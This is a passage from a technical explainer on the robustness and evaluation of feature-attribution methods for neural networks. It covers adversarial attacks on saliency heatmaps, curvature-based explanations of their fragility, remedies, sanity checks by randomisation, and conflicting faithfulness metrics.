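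$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right),$$

which rounds off the corner at zero. The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. They then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked.

Influence functions were easier to attack because only one factor in their formula depends on the test image. The researchers needed only a single step, chosen to lower the influence of the three top-ranked training images.

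### How far the explanations moved

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. It tested heatmaps from the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and colleagues compared heatmaps by rank correlation, which is 1 when the pixels keep their order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They also measured the share of the top 1,000 pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

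Random noise alone changed which pixels ranked as most important. When every pixel was randomly made 8 brightness levels lighter or darker, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. A viewer would notice less change than this figure suggests, because the overlap measure counts a pixel as lost even when its importance has moved to the pixel next to it. An appendix reports that random noise changed small pockets within the heatmaps but did not substantially change their overall shape. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for someone who relies on individual feature scores than for someone who looks at the general area.

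The deliberate attacks were far more effective than noise at changing the heatmaps, and they did not significantly change the network's confidence. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were similarly effective by both measures, but the mass-centre attack produced more visible changes. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, though the attacks still succeeded. The attacks also worked against Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of LRP, in a smaller test on 100 images. In the best-known example of a targeted attack, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck" while all three heatmaps shifted to a cloud above the truck. There are no average figures for targeted attacks because each image needs its own target region.

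To test influence functions, the researchers retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on held-out pictures. Across 200 test images attacked with ε = 8, only about two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Slightly larger random noise still left a rank correlation of 0.8. For one picture of a sunflower, the most influential training images were originally of sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, they were of pink and red roses, even though the network had become more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

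Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heatmap match a picture of their choice. Their search minimises

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ the target heatmap, $g$ the network's output for all classes and γ the weight on keeping that output fixed. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and they produced a heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, on the network VGG-16. Every label stayed the same, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

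Both attacks use the network's gradients, so in this form they require full access to the model. A company that supplies a model and its explanations has that access, but a loan applicant usually doesn't.

### Why curvature makes heatmaps fragile

The input gradient is a slope, and the rate at which a slope changes is curvature. For a small change δ,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

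where $S$ is the class score and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient heatmap is the same everywhere and nobody can attack it.

Ghorbani and colleagues then consider the simplest model with some curvature, a single unit $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and a perturbation changes every entry by the same relative amount,

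$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker can make $w \cdot \delta$ grow with the number of pixels by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear score. If $d$ weights have equal size and their squares add up to 1, $w \cdot \delta$ reaches $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, so the same ε has seven times the effect on the larger picture. As this predicts, the CIFAR-10 images resisted attack better than the ImageNet ones, although the two experiments also used different networks.

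This argument is incomplete because every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so scaling the heatmap to add up to 1 cancels the change. With weights of 3 and 1, the scaled heatmap is (0.75, 0.25) for every input with a nonzero slope. The one-unit model explains why the size of a gradient is fragile, but it cannot produce the changes in pixel ranking that the experiments measured.

A changed ranking needs at least two units with different weights. For $S = v_1\, g(w_1 \cdot x) + v_2\, g(w_2 \cdot x)$ the gradient is

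$$v_1\, g'(w_1 \cdot x)\, w_1 + v_2\, g'(w_2 \cdot x)\, w_2.$$

A perturbation can now raise one slope and lower the other, which shifts importance from the pixels in $w_1$ to those in $w_2$. Each slope remains easier to change when there are more pixels, so the argument about dimension still holds.

Having more units also explains how the label can stay the same while the heatmap changes. In the one-unit model, the direction that changes the gradient fastest also changes the score fastest. An appendix to the paper shows that these two directions generally differ in a network with several units. The researchers also measured the angle between the directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the 200 flower images, and concluded that an explanation's fragility can be independent of the prediction's.

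Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the images that get one particular score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score constant while the gradient turns with every bend. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p, p_0),$$

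where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the area, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. The bound holds for softplus networks in areas where the gradient doesn't get close to zero. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β. Its surface consists of flat facets that meet at sharp edges, and at an edge the bound gives no protection at all.

### Two nearly equal features

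A model with two features is enough to see such an edge:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

For positive inputs this is a small ReLU network, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$. Take the input (1.00, 0.99) and move it to (0.99, 1.00). Each feature changes by 0.01 and the output stays at 1.00. With a baseline of (0, 0), the methods give these results:

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
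|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1.00. If it joins second, it raises the score from 0.99 to 1.00. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 1.00 and 0.01, which is 0.505.

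Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the heatmaps to the fragility of the network itself, not to the explanation methods. A heatmap based on gradients measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at one input, and it measures this correctly both before and after the attack. In their words, "it's doing what it is supposed to do".

The example supports them for the input gradient. At (1.00, 0.99), a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a tiny increase in $x_2$ doesn't change it. After the move, the roles are swapped, and the gradient correctly reflects this. But it's odd to call this model fragile, because its output never changes by more than the larger of the two input changes. Only its slope jumps, and Shapley values computed from the same function and the same baseline hardly move. So the explanation jumps because the model has a sharp edge and the method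 measures only the slope. Sarpong and Commey likewise trace adversarial manipulation to the mathematical choices behind each method.

The defence is weaker for integrated gradients, which are meant to divide the credit for the whole output, not to report a slope. When two features contribute almost equally, one gets all the credit and the other gets none, because the straight path from (0, 0) never crosses the edge at $x_1 = x_2$. From a baseline of (0, 0.5), the results are (0.02, 0.48) before the move and (0, 0.50) after it, so the jump disappears. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proved more generally that there may be no limit on how fast integrated gradients change as the input moves if the model contains ReLU or max operations, but that there is a limit if the model's gradient changes smoothly. Averaging along a path may be why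 integrated gradients held up best in the experiments, but it does not guarantee stability for a ReLU network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, put a number on this kind of instability. For an explanation $e$, they search a small neighbourhood of $x$ for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

which is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. Between the two points in the table, the ratio is 100 for the input gradient and 1 for Shapley values. Closer to the edge, the ratio for the gradient grows without limit.

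SHAP did worse in their experiments than in the table. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations varied a lot between neighbouring inputs to a small neural network and also varied for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods of this kind, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient methods. An exact Shapley value is an average of differences between outputs, so it can change by at most twice as much as the outputs do. But those outputs include the model's scores for artificial mixtures of the input and the baseline, and a random forest's scores change in steps. The ratio also sets no condition on the model's output, so some of the instability may come from the forest itself. LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP also add random variation.

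In other cases from the same study, the model clearly didn't cause the explanation to change. When the researchers added a little noise to handwritten digits, the network's probability for the digit barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed greatly. Altering a photograph of a dog lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap looked very different.

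### When an explanation ought to change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want similar inputs to have similar explanations, but they accept that this depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, including any noise the model responds to. Someone who wants to learn about what is being modelled, such as a disease, should see only the features that the model uses consistently. They argue that the explanation may then have to be more stable than the model.

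Sometimes, though, an explanation that stays the same for similar inputs is wrong. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, describe a website that rejects a profile picture if the person doesn't stand out enough from the background. The score is the squared difference in brightness between person and background. Suppose the site requires a difference of 0.2 in either direction, and the applicant can change it by at most 0.2. A person who is 0.01 brighter than the background can then succeed only by becoming brighter, and one who is 0.01 darker only by becoming darker. The two photographs look the same, but giving both applicants the same advice would be wrong for one of them.

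An explanation that changes gradually from "brighter" to "darker" has to pass through zero, where it gives no advice even though either change would work. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for any reasonable way of measuring what the applicant wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both point towards a successful change and vary continuously with the input. They proved only that such models exist, and linear models are not among them. One way around the problem is to return several explanations at once, so the website could tell the applicant that both directions work.

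In the max model, by contrast, an applicant can raise the output by 0.05 through either feature, before or after the move, but can lower it to 0.9 only by lowering both. The useful advice is almost the same at the two points, so nothing in the applicant's situation justifies a flip from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) use transformations that leave the model's output unchanged by design, so they don't have to decide what counts as a small change. If a heartbeat recording is shifted in time, for example, the heatmap should shift by the same amount, while the list of influential training examples should stay the same. Some methods fail this test. Gradient SHAP, a sampled relative of integrated gradients, gave different heatmaps for two versions of a T-shirt picture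 that the model scored identically. Averaging the explanations over many such transformations improves the results.

An explanation can pass that test and still be unstable. Swapping the two inputs of the max model leaves its output the same, and (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are swapped versions of each other. An explanation that changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between these inputs follows the swap exactly, but it fails the separate requirement that explanations change gradually near a tie.

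Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests count the network's own weakness as a fault of the attribution method, because the network may treat two images differently even when they look alike to a person. For one example image, the network misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. They propose comparing explanations only between nearby images that also get nearly the same class score, and they train an image generator to produce such pairs.

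This is a fair objection to tests that add noise without checking the output. It is much weaker against Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept the outputs for all classes almost constant and could still choose the heatmap. In the max example, the output doesn't change at all. The main finding still holds under the stricter definition because similar outputs do not imply similar slopes.

Stability also does not show that an explanation is right. A method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable under small changes to the pixels, whichever parts of the picture the model had used. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) criticises earlier defences on the same grounds, since a very stable heatmap can keep highlighting a misleading region.

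### Making explanations steadier

The remedy that needs the least computation changes only how the heatmap is produced. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus for the heatmap and keep the original network for the prediction. In the max model with β = 10, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) becomes (0.525, 0.475), and after the move it is (0.475, 0.525). On manipulated photographs, lowering β recovered the original heatmap. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap directly, but with much less success. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also found that heatmaps averaged over random noise withstood attacks better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet.

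The drawback of the softplus swap is that the heatmap now describes a different network from the one that made the prediction. A large β keeps the two networks nearly the same but gives weak protection, while a small β can make them differ a great deal. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested a swap of this kind on a ten-class image network. The swapped network's heatmaps were almost impossible to change, but its accuracy was only 10%, no better than guessing.

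Another approach is to train a network with less curvature, so that the steadier heatmap comes from the network in use. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested limiting the size of the weights during training. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* by penalising large weights. They also used softplus units from the start and added a penalty on the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from random directions.

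They tested the result on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise and correlating the heatmaps before and after. For the input gradient the correlation rose from 0.32 in an ordinary network to 0.73, for integrated gradients from 0.53 to 0.82, and for LRP from 0.91 to 0.98. Accuracy fell slightly at moderate settings and a lot at strong ones. These figures measure resistance to random noise, not to changes chosen to alter the heatmap as much as possible, although the accompanying theory does limit how far any small change can move a gradient heatmap.

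Other researchers borrow from adversarial training. IG-NORM penalizes the largest change in integrated gradients that its search can find within the limit ε. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) points out that such training guarantees nothing about perturbations the search missed, and proposes a bound that covers them. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) aims for a guarantee by averaging explanations over uniform noise.

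The newest remedy adds almost no computation to training. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that ordinary training makes gradient heatmaps steadier if the learning rate is high enough. The learning rate, η, is the size of the steps in which training adjusts the parameters. In the simplest case, training can settle only where the curvature of the error is below $2/\eta$, because at higher curvature each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Large steps therefore lead to regions where the error is flatter with respect to the parameters. A heatmap depends on the input, but the researchers proved that flatness in the parameters carries over to flatness in the input under idealised conditions, including that training has nearly converged and that the error is smooth.

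They compared the remedies on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their sensitivity score scales two heatmaps to length 1 and measures the distance between them after the worst perturbation found, with a deduction if the output changed. It runs from about 0 to 2. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the averages were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the heatmap | Cost |
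|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | Standard |
| Smoother units, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | Standard |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | Standard |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | About four times as slow |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | Extra passes at every step |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | Standard |

If the output stays the same, a score of 0.61 means that the heatmap turned by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The high learning rate matched the better remedies on stability and came within a point of the best accuracy, without extra computation. The scores varied widely between images, though. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, had less room to improve, and its sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

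The remedy often fails for another kind of explanation, the attention heatmaps of transformers. A transformer divides the picture into patches and computes attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1 and determine how much each patch draws on the others. Many tools display these weights as a heatmap. The weights come from a function called softmax, which behaves like the max model when its inputs are large. Inputs of 1.00 and 0.99 give weights of about 0.50 each. Multiplying both inputs by 500 changes the weights to about 0.993 and 0.007, and swapping the inputs swaps the weights. High learning rates tend to enlarge these inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that larger inputs allow attention to concentrate on fewer patches, which gives an attacker more room to move it, so the same training that steadies a gradient heatmap can make an attention heatmap less stable.

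When they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, a high learning rate made the attention heatmaps more stable too. The improvement depended heavily on which function replaced softmax, and replacing softmax rules out reusing the weights of existing pretrained models. In all of their experiments, they trained fairly small networks from scratch, so they did not test whether a high learning rate helps with the large pretrained transformers that most developers start from.

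## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still have nothing to do with the model. Checking it directly is hard because nobody knows which pixels a large network used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmaps indirectly, by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its heatmap changed. If the heatmap stayed the same, it could not have depended on what the network had learned.

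A heatmap may work like an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. An edge detector still outlines the bird in a photograph of a bird, and a viewer who expects the network to look at the bird may mistake the outline for an explanation.

### Random parameters and shuffled labels

In the parameter test, the researchers replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step they compute a new heatmap for the same image and compare it with the original. They also randomise single layers while leaving the rest intact. A faithful explanation has to change when the parameters do. In a linear model, for example, the input gradient is the list of weights, so new weights give a new explanation.

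In the label test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it matches more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only memorise random labels, so on new images it does no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those heatmaps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

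Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, whose parameters they randomised in 17 steps, and on small networks for pictures of digits and clothes. They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation between two heatmaps, keeping the plus and minus signs
- the same correlation after dropping the signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch
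- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a picture

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's. Their heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation's heatmap did change visibly when the model was trained on shuffled labels, but it still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

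Integrated gradients and gradient × input pass or fail the randomization test depending on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the HOG correlation all stayed high. The signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layer was randomized. This happens because both methods multiply the gradient by the input. For example, if a digit has four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), and two models give the unrelated gradients (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and (−0.1, 0.6, −0.3, 0.2), the products are (0, 0, 0.2, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.3, 0.2). A black pixel gets zero whatever the gradient is, so both products highlight the same two pixels, and the difference between the models shows up in the signs.

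Even the plain gradient can trace edges in a simple enough network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed one with a single 3-by-3 filter, ReLU units and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges show up in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

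### Objections to the verdicts

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between heatmaps from random and trained networks to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks might respond to it, and a heatmap highlighting the digit would be correct for each. Photographs in ImageNet often have one centred object, which creates the same problem.

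Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks that a trained network can solve only by using a part of the image that a random network would not favor. In one task, each picture contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learns to classify the digit and another the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, two photographs sit side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the correct object, and their heatmaps differed clearly from those for a random network. The evidence is mainly example heatmaps compared by eye, a kind of inspection Adebayo and colleagues distrust, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation does not ignore the model altogether. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores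 it, but they doubt that the randomization test is strict enough to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a conflict between two kinds of test. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the input gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although they do worse when parameters are randomised. (Several members of the team had also invented LRP.)

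Part of the conflict comes from the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average values of two patches and is never more than 1. The other compares their patterns, and for patches $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\frac{c + 2\operatorname{cov}(A, B)}{c + \operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B)},$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero. If each has a variance of 0.05 and $c$ is 0.0009, a common value for pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity is below 0.01. Noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result in a test that rewards dissimilarity, although it contains no information about the model. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they do so well.

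The other part comes from the randomisation itself, which starts at the top and leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to dominate the layers above. A theorem in the paper shows that when one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones after a single layer was randomised, so a faithful explanation should stay similar too.

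Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the parameters at all, but that a lower similarity score does not make a method better. Their conclusion seems right, and the original warning still applies to any explanation that stays the same after a model's behaviour has changed completely.

Later results confirm that the outcome of a randomisation test depends heavily on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which would suggest a clear failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of the patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and KernelSHAP kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 on two networks while their rank correlation was low. Both methods score segments cut from the input image,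 so the segment outlines appear in every heatmap regardless of the model. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, a 2024 version of the test by Hedström and colleagues averages over noisy copies of the input to get steadier results. Sarpong and Commey treat both original tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

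### Sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed three criteria that do not require changing the model. Here $g(x)$ is the list of attributions at input $x$.

Low sensitivity is a form of explanation robustness, measured between real data points instead of under attack. For the data points $z$ within a distance $r$ of $x$ that get the same output, the maximum sensitivity is

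$$\mu_M = \max_{z}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(z)\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two explanations. A second version takes the average instead of the maximum.

High faithfulness means that the attributions predict what happens when features go back to their baseline values. The researchers pick many random sets $S$ of a fixed size and compute the correlation

$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g(x)_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\Big).$$

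This measure is a correlation, so doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. It is also undefined when the scores don't vary. For the approved loan applicant, resetting income or savings alone never changes the score, so we can't use the correlation to choose between the two ways of dividing the credit.

Low complexity means that few features carry most of the credit. If $p_i$ is the absolute attribution of feature $i$ divided by the total, complexity is the entropy

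$$\mu_C = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. Integrated gradients divided the loan score into (2/3, 1/3), which gives 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.92 bits. Shapley values gave (1/2, 1/2), which is exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two features. The integrated gradients explanation is therefore slightly simpler, but that is not evidence that it is more accurate. An explanation that gave all the credit to income would have a complexity of zero.

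*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this conflict between faithfulness and complexity as common. The survey also found that papers use the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity. It adds a property called homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

Bhatt and colleagues scored six explanation methods on faithfulness and sensitivity, and none was best in every test. SHAP was the most faithful on two small datasets, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.68. On hospital records from the MIMIC database, DeepLIFT scored 0.84 with sets of 10 features and a baseline of zero. Its score fell to 0.54 when the baseline was an average patient, and to 0.43 with larger feature sets. The least sensitive method was different on each of the three datasets.

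### Averaging several explanations

If no method is best, one option is to combine several. Bhatt began this work with Pradeep Ravikumar and Moura in a 2019 preprint, *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, and the 2020 paper develops it. The simplest combination is the mean of the attributions. Whatever the ideal explanation is, the mean is no farther from it than the individual methods are on average. But the mean can easily be worse than the best method, and averaging does not remove an error that all the methods share.

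The mean can also be more complex than the explanations it averages. If one method gives (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), each has a complexity of zero, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has a complexity of 1 bit. The researchers designed two searches for simpler combinations. The first moves from each explanation towards the mean, and from the mean towards each explanation, changing one feature at a time as long as complexity falls. The second repeatedly takes pairs of explanations and looks for the simplest point on the line between them. For one image of a handwritten 4, the simplest single method had a complexity of 5.3 bits, and the two searches reached 5.2 and 4.6 bits. In the loan example, the second search would return the integrated gradients, because every mixture of them with the Shapley values is more complex.

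To lower sensitivity, they proposed Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), which explains a case through similar past cases. It finds the training examples $z$ nearest to $x$ and averages their SHAP explanations, giving closer examples more weight:

$$g_{\text{AVA}}(x) = \frac{\sum_z g_{\text{SHAP}}(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_z 1/\rho(x,z)},$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between two inputs. The researchers compare this to a doctor who draws on earlier patients.

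| Dataset | Average sensitivity, SHAP → AVA | Maximum sensitivity, SHAP → AVA | Complexity in bits, SHAP → AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.52 | 2.80 → 2.78 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 0.22 → 0.13 | 1.20 → 1.18 | 1.96 → 1.79 |
| MIMIC (hospital records) | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 3.36 → 3.77 |

Sensitivity fell on all three datasets, though worst-case sensitivity fell only slightly on Iris, and the explanations of hospital records became more complex. The results for AVA omit faithfulness, the criterion most at risk. AVA's formula uses the neighbours' explanations and not the patient's own, so a patient with an unusual reading could get an explanation that fits the neighbours but not that patient.

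### Why deletion tests are disputed

Many tests of faithfulness, including the one by Bhatt and colleagues, remove features and measure how the model's score changes. In a deletion test, the developer removes the highest-ranked pixels first and plots the class score, which falls quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

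A network has no input value that means "pixel absent", so the developer has to replace removed pixels with other values, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the removed pixels may have mattered, or the network may be behaving erratically on an unfamiliar image. Tables have the same problem, as in the earlier example of a bank where savings always equal half of income.

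The value used to replace removed pixels also biases the result. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, point out that painting pixels black changes bright pixels a lot and dark ones hardly at all. The test therefore favours explanations that highlight bright areas and miss dark objects, such as a black dog. Filling in the removed pixels with a generative model makes the picture more realistic but introduces that model's own biases.

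Their alternative uses adversarial examples. For a set of features $S$, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the label while leaving all other features alone:

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x + \delta) \ne \text{label}(x), \;\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S.$$

If an explanation has found the important features, a small change to them should be enough to flip the model's label, while an attack restricted to the other features should need a large change. Images altered this way stay closer to the originals than images with regions removed. But finding the smallest change that flips the label is intractable for large networks, so in practice the result depends on how good the attack is. The test also identifies what could flip the label, which may differ from what produced the model's score.

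Remove and retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, deals with strange inputs in another way. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the developer removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on the modified images. If the pixels were important, the new classifier should be much less accurate. Images with missing pixels are no longer unusual for this classifier, but it is a different model from the one being examined. At the bank where savings track income, a model might use income alone. If the developer deletes income and retrains, the new model can use savings and be just as accurate, so the test would wrongly suggest that income had not mattered. A retrained image classifier can also learn the label from the shape of the removed area, such as a hole shaped like a dog.

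### Measures of faithfulness that contradict each other

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures can rank the same explanations in different orders, even on a tiny model without noise. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict changes in the score. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed.

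The example has four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation's selection is its top two features.

| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
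| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on a different measure. The attributions in the top row match the four single drops exactly, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 score only 1 out of 20 on their own, because their effect in this model depends on the other features. Features 2 and 3 score 7 on their own, the most of the three selections. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, since it leaves only features 1 and 2, which score 1. The correlation that Bhatt and colleagues use, applied to single features, agrees with infidelity in ranking the top row first, with values of 1.00, −0.10 and −0.36 from top to bottom.

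A constructed example proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for heatmaps and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of attributions could be a prediction about small changes, a ranking, or a claim that some features are enough for the decision, and each needs its own test.

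Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use of an explanation should settle which claim to test. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down. The law requires a lender to give the "principal reasons" for a denial, and official guidance requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but it does not prescribe a method. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and listing the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices justifies some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open. The notices are meant to deter discrimination, which requires giving the true grounds for the denial, and to help applicants do better next time, which also requires showing them where they fell short.

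### The impossibility theorem

Helping an applicant requires predicting what would happen if one feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large family of methods cannot guarantee such predictions.

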